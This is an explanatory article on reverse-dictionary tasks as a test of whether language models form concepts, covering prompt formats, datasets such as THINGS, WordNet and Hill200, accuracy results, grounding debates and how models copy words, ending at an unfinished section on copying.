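# Reverse-dictionary tasks as a test of conceptual inference in language models, and how they differ from word repetition

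## What is a reverse-dictionary task, and how is it given to a language model?

A reverse-dictionary task is to find the word that matches a description. For example, the answer to "a small very thin pancake" is "crepe". People have long used reverse dictionaries to find words they can't think of, and computer scientists have built programs that search for them. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the task as a test of whether large language models are capable of conceptual inference, which means working out which concept a description picks out rather than copying or looking up a string of letters. For comparison, they also gave the models a word-repetition task, where the input is "crepe" and the correct answer is also "crepe". A system can do that perfectly without using the word's meaning.

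The target word is the word that counts as correct. It can be ambiguous on its own. Open English Wordnet, an online lexical database, lists three noun senses for "crepe" (the pancake, a crinkled paper for decorations, and a thin fabric with a crinkled surface), but the description fits only the pancake.

### From writers' aid to trained systems

Reverse dictionaries were originally meant to help people who know what they mean but cannot find the word, known as the tip-of-the-tongue state. Printed versions were on sale by the 1970s, and novelists, copywriters and translators use the online ones. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-channel Reverse Dictionary Model*, write that reverse dictionaries can also help language learners with a small vocabulary and people with a form of anomia, a neurological disorder in which a person can recognise and describe an object but cannot name it.

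Early computer systems stored many definitions and searched for the one closest to the user's query. OneLook, a popular website of this kind, searches more than a thousand dictionaries. But people do not describe words the way dictionaries define them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user types "a road where cars go very quickly without stopping" and wants "expressway", which a dictionary defines as "a wide road that allows traffic to travel fast". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but they share only the words "a" and "road".

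Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, addressed this problem with a neural network. They began with word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program had learned these vectors from about 8 billion words of text, so that words with similar uses had similar vectors. The researchers then trained a network to take in a definition and produce a vector close to that of the defined word, using roughly 900,000 word-definition pairs from five dictionaries and Simple Wikipedia. To answer a query, the system returns the words whose vectors are nearest to the network's output. For "a native of a cold country" it returned "eskimo" and "scandinavian", although the training definitions of those words did not mention cold. Oddly, a simpler version that ignored the order of the words in the description did about as well as the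 full one.

Rare words remained difficult because a program trained on only a few examples of a word learns a poor vector for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their system to predict the target word's vector along with its part of speech, its category, its meaningful parts (such as "way" in "expressway") and the basic units of meaning that a hand-built database assigns to it. Each candidate word's final score is a weighted sum of these predictions.

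Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *BERT for Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Reverse Dictionary*, started instead from BERT, a language model that Google had trained to fill in blanks in text. They placed a row of blanks in front of the definition and trained BERT further to fill them with the target word. BERT works with pieces of words, so one word may need several blanks. If a word consists of the pieces b₁ to bₖ, its score is

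S(word) = S₁(b₁) + S₂(b₂) + … + Sₖ(bₖ),

where Sᵢ(bᵢ) is the score BERT gives to piece bᵢ in blank i. Five blanks were enough for at least 99% of the English words in the training data. The system cannot return a word with more pieces than that.

Hill, Zhang, Yan and their respective colleagues all trained their systems on the task they tested, and all the systems produced a ranked list of candidate words. A typical measure of success was how often the target word appeared in the top ten or the top hundred. A ranked list suits a writer, who can scan it for the right word. In their 2024 proposal, Xu and colleagues used language models with no special training for the task and accepted a single answer instead of a ranked list.

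### How a language model continues a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Crepe" may be one token or two, depending on the model. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. Training runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that govern its computations, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. To write, the model adds one token to the text, computes the probabilities for the longer text, and repeats.

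A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train a base model further, to follow instructions and hold a conversation, before they put it into a chatbot. Many open models come in both forms. For instance, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) covers both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple one-word tasks, such as giving an antonym or a French translation. The reverse-dictionary studies used base models. Xu and colleagues tested 15 of them in 2024, with between about 1 and 13 billion parameters. The follow-up by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (PNAS, 2025), covered 67, and its main results come from LLaMA3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The choice of base models matters because the 2025 paper is about what a system can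 learn from predicting text alone.

A base model continues text, and one plausible continuation of a question is another question. So the experimenter writes a prompt that sets up a pattern and leaves the last line unfinished. The solved examples at the top of the prompt, called demonstrations, do not change the model's parameters. They alter its predictions only because they are part of the text it has to continue, an effect known as in-context learning.

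Here is a short reverse-dictionary prompt in the format of the two papers, with two demonstrations and a query:

```
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒ dog
a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa ⇒ giraffe
a small very thin pancake ⇒
```

The correct continuation is "crepe". And here is the matching word-repetition prompt, which Xu and colleagues label W2W, for "word to word":

```
dog ⇒ dog
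giraffe ⇒ giraffe
crepe ⇒
```

The correct continuation is again "crepe", and the two prompts differ only in what is to the left of the arrows. In the repetition prompt, the answer appears just before the final arrow, so the model can simply copy it, as it could a nonsense word. The word "crepe" does not appear in the reverse-dictionary prompt, so the model has to infer it from "small", "thin" and "pancake".

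The real prompts are usually longer. In 2024 Xu and colleagues tried between 1 and 48 demonstrations and used 24 for most of their further analyses. They also tried a version with no demonstrations, in which the description is followed directly by the words "can be called as", and the models did noticeably worse.

### The vector at the arrow

Researchers can also use the two prompts to compare what happens inside the model before it answers. These models are Transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands) for each token, using only that token and those before it. This vector is the model's internal representation at that position and layer.

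The one that matters here belongs to the last arrow. By then the model has processed the whole description and has not yet produced any of the answer, and its probabilities for the first token of the answer come from the top-layer vector at that position. In the notation of Xu and colleagues in 2025, the model first forms a vector for a concept c,

h_c = encode(description | context),

where the context is the set of demonstrations, and then produces a term from it, predict(h_c). In practice they took h_c from the last layer but one. The same spot exists in the word-repetition prompt, so they could set the vector that precedes "crepe" after a description beside the vector that precedes "crepe" after "crepe".

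The 2024 paper describes the arrow vector as a "summary" of the input, which is a reasonable working assumption. But training adjusts the model so that this vector helps predict the text that follows, and a vector could do that well while leaving out much of what a person knows about crepes.

### Where the descriptions come from

Most of the descriptions belong to THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts that Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built for research on how people recognise objects. They began with about 40,000 English words and expressions for which other researchers had collected concreteness ratings from 1 to 5, and kept the 8,671 nouns that scored at least 4. They then removed by hand whatever they could not show in a photograph of a single object or did not want to include, such as people in roles ("doctor"), places one can walk around in ("garden"), internal organs,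 dragons and the moon. They separated the remaining words by meaning, so "bat" became two concepts, the animal and the sports equipment. Finally, they showed a picture of each of 3,228 candidates to at least ten online workers and dropped the candidates that too few of them called by the expected name.

The remaining words are not typical of the whole vocabulary, because they all name things that people can picture and usually agree on a name for. About 89% of these things are inanimate, and roughly one in eight is something to eat or drink. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose them as a favourable case, in which a model that has the ability should be able to show it. Hebart and colleagues confirmed that people can name the items from pictures, but this does not guarantee that people can name them from definitions.

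WordNet, a large lexical database that groups synonyms and gives each group a short definition, supplies a second set of descriptions. The pancake definition of "crepe" comes from WordNet. Because 1,797 of the THINGS concepts are linked to WordNet, Xu and colleagues could test the same objects again in 2024 with different wording. They also tested some models on all 117,659 words in WordNet. The 2025 paper used a smaller selection of 21,402 concepts, including verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It also added three new descriptions for every THINGS concept, which GPT-3.5 wrote and the researchers checked by hand.

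One drawback of using dictionary definitions as test items is that a language model may have seen them during training. A third set uses descriptions written by people instead. Hill and colleagues picked 200 common nouns, verbs and adjectives and asked ten native English speakers to describe each in a sentence. Two other people then listed up to three words that fitted each description. If neither listed the target word, the writer had to try again, which happened for only 6 of the 200 words. The descriptions sound like ordinary speech. For example, "prefer" is described as "when you like one thing more than another thing". Xu and colleagues call this set Hill200. It is small, but it is the only set on which they could compare language models directly with the systems of Zhang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues.

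### How the answers are scored

The researchers use greedy decoding, in which the model adds the most probable token at every step. After "crepe", a base model will typically start a new line and generate another description, so they keep only the text before the first line break.

They then compare the result with the target word and count it as correct only if it is identical to that word or to a listed synonym. Exact-match accuracy is the share of queries answered correctly. For example, WordNet lists "crape" and "French pancake" as synonyms for the pancake sense of "crepe", so either would be correct if WordNet's list were used. "Pancake" and "thin pancake" would be wrong under this rule, although both are reasonable answers.

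Each score is an average over five runs with different demonstrations. Because greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, differences between runs come from the choice of demonstrations rather than from random sampling. In the 2025 study, the researchers set aside a random 20% of the concepts (about 370 for THINGS) to supply the demonstrations and usually tested the models on the rest. In that setup, the answer to a query never appeared among the demonstrations.

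The Hill200 words have no list of synonyms, so the scoring rule is stricter for them. For example, a model that answers "favor" to the description of "prefer" gets no credit.

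## Why might finding the word for a description show that a model has the concept?

A word-repetition prompt contains its own answer, so a model can complete it without knowing what the word means. Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted a task in which the model has to get from a meaning to a word, and they illustrated it with a friend's story about a hike: "I glimpsed some sharp spikes before it quickly disappeared into the woods." A listener thinks of a hedgehog or a porcupine, but not a sea urchin, which has spikes but doesn't live in woods. The friend never names the animal, so the listener has to combine the clues to find one that fits them all.

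Finding the word for a dictionary definition is an easier case of the same thing, since a definition gives away much more than the friend did. Taken together, the 2024 and 2025 papers make roughly this argument:

1. The target word does not appear in the description, so the model cannot copy it.
2. No single word in the description is enough. Many things are small, many are thin, and there are several kinds of pancake. The model has to combine the words to arrive at "crepe".
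3. Different descriptions of one thing must lead to one word. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" have no words in common, but the answer to both is "moon".
4. A description can single out a concept where an ambiguous word such as "bat" cannot.
5. So a model that reliably finds the right word must be forming a representation of the thing described that does not depend on the wording. That representation is a concept.

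The moon example provides most of the support for this argument. Ruling out copying excludes only one shortcut, and a single word in a description, such as "pancake", can narrow the choice a great deal. But a system that relied on surface wording would have no reason to treat the two descriptions of the moon alike. The ambiguity of "bat" is a problem more for the researcher than for the model. In earlier studies, researchers gave a model a word and examined the vector it computed, so with "bat" they could not be sure which concept the vector represented. With a description, they know in advance which concept is meant.

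### From a vector to a concept

In the 2025 notation of Xu and colleagues, "encode" turns a description into the vector at the final arrow, and "predict" turns that vector into a word. If d₁ and d₂ are the two descriptions of the moon, a model passes when

predict(encode(d₁ | context)) = predict(encode(d₂ | context)) = "moon".

This condition applies only to the output. The two vectors could be very different and still both lead to "moon", just as a table could list "moon" in two unrelated rows. The notation fits word repetition equally well, since the model encodes "crepe" into a vector and predicts "crepe" from it. It is therefore a further assumption that the vector between the description and the word represents a concept.

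For Xu and colleagues, a concept captures regularities in the world, leaves out irrelevant detail and carries over to new situations. Someone with the concept of the sun can watch it set, long for its warmth in winter, and follow a comparison between the solar system and an atom. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, describe a similar view common in psychology, that a word points to part of what a person knows about the world. In their example, Marjorie tells Todd that she has to miss a reception because of Fred, and that Fred is her dog. Todd understands because he knows that dogs need to eat, go outside and have company, none of which is in the definition "a domesticated descendant of the wolf".

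If a vector led to the word "dog" but was of no use for anything else, it would be more like a label than a concept. The network that Hill and colleagues built in 2015 could find words for definitions even when it ignored word order, and it would be odd to conclude from this that it had the concept of a dog. The same score from a language model is more interesting because nobody trained the model for the task, but the score alone doesn't show what produced it. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the vectors with human judgments and brain recordings.

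Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it knows, from its performance, which is what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare minds with machines often neglect this difference. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys because they lack motor control, but they seem to know that things fall. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer if an object floats unsupported. Sometimes a fairer test confirms that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

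Firestone mainly warns against reading too much into failure. The reverse-dictionary studies fit his advice because their demonstrations make clear what kind of answer the researchers want, and the words name familiar objects. But he also notes that people and machines can perform alike for different reasons, which is a bigger problem for the argument above. A person who answers "crepe" has probably thought of a crepe, while a model might have stored the definition during training.

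### Knowing the thing without finding the word

People can have a concept and still fail the test, as when a word is on the tip of their tongue. The 2024 paper *On the Tip of the Tongue* takes its title from this state. Brown and McNeill (1966) conducted the first laboratory study of it, *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, using what was essentially a reverse-dictionary task. They read dictionary definitions of 49 uncommon words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students and asked for the words. Students who felt sure they knew a word but could not produce it wrote down whatever they could about it.

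This happened 360 times. In 233 of those cases, the student either recognised the word when the experimenters read it out or had been looking for a different word and recalled it. Brown and McNeill found that in these cases the students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. For "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, they came up with similar-sounding words, such as "Saipan" and "sarong", and words with similar meanings, such as "barge", "houseboat" and "junk".

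The boat answers are the most relevant evidence here, because students who wrote "houseboat" had clearly understood all or much of the definition, yet exact-match scoring would give them no credit. The evidence about sound is less straightforward. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, point out that Brown and McNeill assumed that a student in a tip-of-the-tongue state knew the missing word or something like it, and that later studies have not supported this assumption. They also report that recent work has challenged the idea that recalling fragments of the word causes the feeling. Neither criticism affects the simpler point that understanding a description is separate from retrieving its word.

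Some concepts have no word of their own. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of an "aphid-sized accordion", which anyone can think about but no dictionary lists. So a wrong answer in a reverse-dictionary task is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, particularly when the answer is close in meaning to the correct word.

### Knowing the definition without being able to use it

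In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few exam questions can show that a student has understood a concept because, of the endless possible ways to misunderstand it, people fall into only a limited number of predictable ones. For example, a student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake.

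They state this formally. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

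A keystone is a set of questions about a concept that a person can answer entirely correctly only by understanding the concept. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

The researchers tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of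 the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification, the researchers report a failure rate of 0.55, scaled so that guessing would score 1, which means about 28% of the answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then acknowledged that they did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about 32% of cases, and those of the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. The difference suggests that this incoherence is not inevitable in language models.

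*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that students often memorise definitions without understanding them, so a definition is a poor keystone even for people. It also objects that the study had no human comparison group and that the scaling makes the failure rates look twice as high as they are. The scaling objection is only partly right, because the post halves all the rates for using concepts, but the researchers had doubled only those for classification. The missing comparison group is a real weakness, because the study's central claim is that people who can define a concept do not fail in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. They also ran a simulation in which a model passed the keystone only if it classified several examples correctly as well as giving the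 definition. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

The study found that a model can link a word to its definition without being able to use the concept. Reverse-dictionary tasks also test that link, so the finding is relevant to them, but the comparison is imperfect. The models in the study went from a word to its definition, while a reverse-dictionary task goes the other way. Recognising a sunk-cost fallacy in a Reddit post is also harder than most things one might do with the concept of a crepe. A fuller test would follow the answer "crepe" with a question that requires using the concept, such as whether one could roll a crepe around a banana.

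Newer results suggest that the gap depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) covers questions about what people know and believe. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time, but scored only 27.5% on questions that required using it to predict or judge behaviour. On a second benchmark, the largest gap for any model was 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the questions that required more than identifying the state. Interventions also recovered part of the lost accuracy. In Firestone's terms, that part of the loss was a failure of performance rather than competence.

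### Can text alone supply a concept?

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells an older objection to this idea, a thought experiment that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Someone tries to learn Chinese, as a first language, from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, which are defined by still more. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He raised it as a problem for programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and hoped that combining them with neural networks would help solve it.

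*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) explains that definitions can still teach new words to a reader who already understands enough of the other words. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must learn in some other way, probably through the senses and action, before definitions can supply the rest. Someone who reads "a small very thin pancake" usually knows pancakes from having eaten them, whereas a model trained only on text has learned the word "pancake" from other text.

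Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that such a model cannot learn meaning at all. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, which concern something outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Training text contains only expressions, and Bender and Koller hold that nobody could reconstruct the intents from those alone.

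They illustrate this with a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable and listens to two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages. It learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she needs to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help.

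The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only by intercepting people's messages, would probably do well at a reverse-dictionary task. After enough messages about coconuts, it could answer "coconut" to a description of one, but it still could not pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit. If Bender and Koller are right that meaning can't be learned from text alone, even a perfect score would not show that a model understands the words it produces.

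Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus story assumes that reference, the connection between a word and things in the world, determines meaning. "Justice" has a meaning although there is no object to point at, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on a particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of glass or be bigger than a house, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because of its relation to letters, payment and delivery.

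This is a version of conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking. Text may reveal a lot about these relations because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. They accept that the octopus lacks some knowledge, such as what a coconut looks like, but they treat reference as one part of a concept, important for some words and irrelevant to others.

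The two sides disagree more about whether the octopus's abilities count as meaning than about what those abilities are. The conceptual-role view is most convincing for words like "justice" and "treaty", but nearly all the main test words in the reverse-dictionary task name objects that one can photograph. Knowing what a porcupine looks like is a considerable part of knowing what a porcupine is. Piantadosi and Hill also hold that researchers can find out what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, so correct answers are at best indirect evidence. Xu and colleagues present their 2025 results as support for conceptual role semantics, and they accordingly base their case on relations among the vectors as well as on the score.

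Lake and Murphy object on different grounds. They agree that language has to connect with the world, but they emphasize what people do with words, and list five basic abilities that a theory of word meaning should explain. People describe what they see, choose words to suit their goals, respond to requests, understand new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change their beliefs because of what someone tells them. Lake and Murphy thought that the language models of 2020 were good at judging which words are similar, but connected words too weakly to goals, perception and action. A reverse-dictionary task involves combining words, but barely tests the other four abilities.

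Developers have since trained models on images and on following instructions, which answers some of this, though perhaps not all. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and language models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts, using the properties that models gave for each concept and a separate set of ratings. The models differed from people, and neither instruction training nor training on images eliminated the difference. This is a little surprising if abstract words depend least on contact with the world.

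Xu and colleagues also concede that language models, which produce text token by token, do not necessarily use the vectors from the reverse-dictionary task when they write ordinary text. A model might form a good representation of a crepe when a prompt leads it to, but not use it when writing a recipe.

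## How often do language models find the right word, and what does a miss mean?

LLaMA3-70B, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested for their 2025 paper, gave the target word or a listed synonym for 89.45% of the THINGS descriptions when its prompt included 24 demonstrations. It scored 79.51% with one demonstration and improved only marginally with more than 24. The other 66 models also tended to improve with more demonstrations. In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested 15 smaller models with 24 demonstrations, and scores ranged from 46.5% for Pythia 1.4B to 78.3% for LLaMA2-13B.

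Each run in 2025 covered about 1,480 concepts, so the extra demonstrations cut LLaMA3-70B's misses from about 300 to about 155. The demonstrations describe other objects, so they can hardly have taught the model what a crepe is. About half of the misses with a single demonstration therefore had a cause other than missing knowledge of the concept. Perhaps one example leaves it unclear what kind of answer should follow the arrow.

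Larger models generally do better. The rank correlation between size and accuracy, which would be 1 if every larger model beat every smaller one, was 0.76 in 2024 and 0.915 in 2025. Training data matters too. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 65.5% in 2024, slightly more than Pythia 12B with 63.8%. Of two Falcon models with 7 billion parameters, one scored 72.5% and the other, trained on far less text, scored 67.8%.

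LLaMA3 came out in 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since, so 89% is probably well below what the best models of late 2026 could do. Xu and colleagues used only open models because they needed the internal vectors, which the makers of closed models do not provide. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also covers only open base models, and the largest, Llama-3.1 70B, did best on the task.

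For newer closed models, the closest thing to a reverse-dictionary test uses recently coined Korean words. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) gave models a new word's meaning and the parts it is built from, then asked for the word. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the exact form 60.6% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 58.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 44.6%. The test used only words that the model had failed to define, which helps explain the low scores. The scores are also weak evidence of how well models get from a meaning to a word, because the models did about as well when given only the parts (63.1%, 57.0% and 44.3%).

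### Beyond concrete nouns

Accuracy falls a long way outside the favourable case of nameable objects. In 2024 Xu and colleagues gave six of their models all three sets of descriptions, with 24 demonstrations each time:

| Model | THINGS (objects) | Hill200 (common words) | WordNet (117,659 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 46.5% | 41.8% | 12.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 60.1% | 48.7% | 21.7% |
| Falcon-RW 7B | 67.8% | 62.4% | 28.6% |
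| Falcon 7B | 72.5% | 57.6% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 73.0% | 67.3% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 40.8% |

LLaMA2-13B was about half as accurate on the whole of WordNet as on THINGS, and Pythia 1.4B was little more than a quarter as accurate. In 2025 LLaMA3-70B scored 71.59% on the smaller selection of 21,402 WordNet concepts. The rise from 40.8% to 71.59% is not a measure of progress, because the tests differed as well as the models. The 2025 selection relied on lists of words that other researchers had rated for concreteness and for the age at which people learn them, which probably left out many obscure words. The demonstrations in 2025 also came from WordNet itself, whereas in 2024 they all came from THINGS, so a model that had to find a verb had seen only objects as answers.

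In 2024, Xu and colleagues checked whether three simple properties could predict which WordNet words a model would find. All three correlated only weakly with accuracy. Averaged over the six models, the rank correlation was 0.14 for the word's frequency, 0.12 for the length of its description and 0.08 for its number of senses. Longer descriptions probably help a little because they contain more information.

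The rank correlation for frequency is somewhat misleading, though, because it measures how steadily accuracy rises with frequency. Accuracy was low for rare words, as it was with older systems, but also for the most frequent ones, such as "be", "have", "make" and "take". When accuracy rises with frequency and then falls, the two trends partly cancel out, so the correlation can be close to zero even if frequency has a real effect.

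"Make" and "take" have many senses, and Xu and colleagues suggest that such words are hard to describe precisely. A description of what "take" means in "take a bus" fits "catch" and "ride" equally well. For "take an hour" it fits "last", and for "take a pill" it fits "swallow". A crepe has features that distinguish it from other food, but the senses of "take" share nearly all of their meaning with other verbs. A model can understand such a description completely and still be unable to tell which of several verbs the dictionary was defining.

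Some definitions of nouns are too vague to identify a single word. In *GEAR*, Almeman and Espinosa-Anke (2024) used definitions from ten sources, including Wiktionary and Urban Dictionary. One definition is "a type of shotgun", and the correct answers are "12 gauge" and "greener". On average across the sources, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found a correct word on its first guess for only about a quarter of the definitions.

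### Against systems trained for the task

On Hill200, Zhang and colleagues' older reverse dictionary gave the target word as its first answer for 32% of the descriptions. The best version of Yan and colleagues' older system, built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did so for 43%. LLaMA2-13B, which was not trained as a reverse dictionary, did so for 73.6%.

The gap is large, and the scoring rule if anything understates it, since Hill200 has no synonym lists. But the comparison puts the older systems at a disadvantage because they were designed to produce a list. The RoBERTa system put the target word first or second for at least half of the descriptions. The test words also suit a language model. Hill and colleagues drew them from the 3,000 most frequent words in a large collection of British English and left out the top 100, so the set contains no rare words and none of the most common verbs.

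Results from the older systems also show that a score can be very misleading when the test items come from the training data. Almeman and Espinosa-Anke list results for MS-LSTM, which found the word for 92% of the definitions it had trained on, but only 3% of definitions it had not seen and 1% of the human-written descriptions in Hill200. It had mostly memorized its dictionary. The language models were probably trained on many dictionary definitions too, but their scores show no similar collapse. LLaMA2-13B's score dropped by less than five points between THINGS and Hill200.

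### Words from Mainz

Nearly all the test words so far have been English, and models are trained on enormous amounts of English text. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) tested models on Meenzerisch, the dialect of the German city of Mainz, which people mostly speak rather than write. They digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect, gave 12 open models the Standard German definitions of 1,851 dialect words, and asked for the words. They also asked the models to define each word, and repeated both tasks with 2,000 entries from an English dictionary.

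| Task | Mainz, average | Mainz, best model | English, average | English, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition to word | 0.56% | 1.51% | 58.77% | 82.50% |
| Word to definition | 4.24% | 6.27% | 86.89% | 91.69% |

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, was the best at producing words in both the dialect and English.

Help in the prompt made little difference to how often models produced the right dialect word. Five solved examples raised Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy from 1.03% to 1.24%. It scored 0.76% when given rules, worked out by DeepSeek-R1, that link the dialect to Standard German, such as the ending "-che" for "-chen". Neither change was statistically significant. But on defining dialect words, the rules raised Llama's accuracy from 6.27% to 8.37%, and 50 examples with similar spelling raised it to 9.24%. This makes sense, because a rule about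 endings can help a model recognise a dialect word that resembles a German one, but no rule would let it derive "Schimmes", the Mainz word for hunger, from the definition.

"Schimmes" also illustrates why these failures are not evidence of missing concepts. The dictionary defines it simply as "Hunger", the Standard German word, so a model that fails on this item has been given the concept's ordinary name and lacks only the dialect word. Other failures are harder to interpret. A model might miss "Schwollescheer", which means members of a cavalry troop, because it did not understand the definition. Bui and colleagues could have checked this by asking the models for a Standard German word for each definition, but they did not. Their English comparison shows that the models can do this kind of task, though with different words.

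### Reasons for a miss

A model can miss because it lacks the concept, has the concept but not the word, or gives a reasonable answer that the scoring rule rejects. The score is the same in each case. *Before the Word* (2026) points out that Xu and colleagues did not sort the failures in their 2024 study by type.

A missing concept is the hardest of these to show, because besides missing the word, the model would have to do badly on other questions about the thing, such as whether people eat it or what it is made of.

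New vocabulary gives the clearest examples of having a concept without the word for it. The new Korean word "gapbunssa" means a sudden awkward silence. Anyone who has experienced such a silence has the concept, but only someone who has come across the word could supply it. Multiple-choice questions can sometimes reveal knowledge that open-ended questions miss, much as Brown and McNeill's students could recognise words they had failed to recall. Kim and colleagues had models fill a gap in a sentence by choosing among four expressions. Even for words a model could not define, it chose correctly 85.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers rightly treat this as weaker evidence than a definition, because the sentence offers clues and the model may only need to eliminate the wrong options.

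Exact matching can reject good answers. One definition in Almeman and Espinosa-Anke's collection is "an arsonist", and the accepted answers are "arsonite", "torchman" and "incendiary". A model that answers "firebug" would get no credit, although most English speakers would prefer that word to all three. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary test covering many languages, calls exact matching "unfairly strict" for word translation because a model may give another grammatical form of the right word or put extra text around it. In dialects, spelling also varies. Speakers of Meenzerisch call their city, Mainz, both "Meenz" and "Määnz", and Bui and colleagues compared each answer letter by letter with the dictionary's form. But spelling cannot explain most of the failures in Meenzerisch, because the models did almost as badly at defining the words, where another language model judged the answers by their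 meaning.

The same difference in scoring complicates the English results. On average, the models defined 87% of the English words acceptably but produced only 59% of them from their definitions. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in ability, since people also understand many words they would struggle to think of. But the judge accepted any definition with the right meaning, while the other task accepted only one exact word, so the study cannot show how much of the gap is due to scoring.

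GEAR gives some idea of how near the misses can be. The system asks GPT-4o mini for several guesses g₁ to gₘ, turns each into a vector f(gᵢ) with a separate program, and averages the vectors:

ē = (f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₘ)) / m

The system then returns the dictionary term whose vector is closest in direction to the average vector, ē. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4o mini's own first guess was right for 72.5% of the Hill200 descriptions, and its first five guesses included the target for 83%. With the same prompt, the system's first answer after averaging and matching was right for 93.5%.

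So for at least a tenth of the descriptions, the model's five guesses together pointed to the target word, though none of them was that word. The model had probably understood these descriptions, like the students who wrote "houseboat" for "sampan". But the matching step has an advantage over a model writing freely, because it chooses from a fixed list of terms that is certain to contain the answer. The gain of 21 points therefore overestimates how many correct answers exact matching rejects.

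If a more lenient rule counted any word that fits the description as correct, a model could do well by always naming a broad category. For a description of a crepe, both "pancake" and "food" would be correct. The test would then no longer measure whether the model had worked out which specific thing was being described. Exact matching rarely accepts a bad answer, so its errors are mostly good answers marked wrong.

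## How can a model repeat a word without using its meaning?

Suppose that a word-repetition prompt ends with a word that someone has just made up:

```
hammer ⇒ hammer
crepe ⇒ crepe
blicket ⇒
```

The correct continuation is "blicket". A model can produce it with the rule "output the input", which also produces "hammer" and "crepe", and "blicket" has no meaning that could help the model choose it.

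Researchers have worked out much of how language models copy text. The copying is done by attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another in a Transformer. Each layer has many of them. At each position in the text, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one. It then adds information from the heavily weighted positions to the vector at the current position.

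### Copying piece by piece

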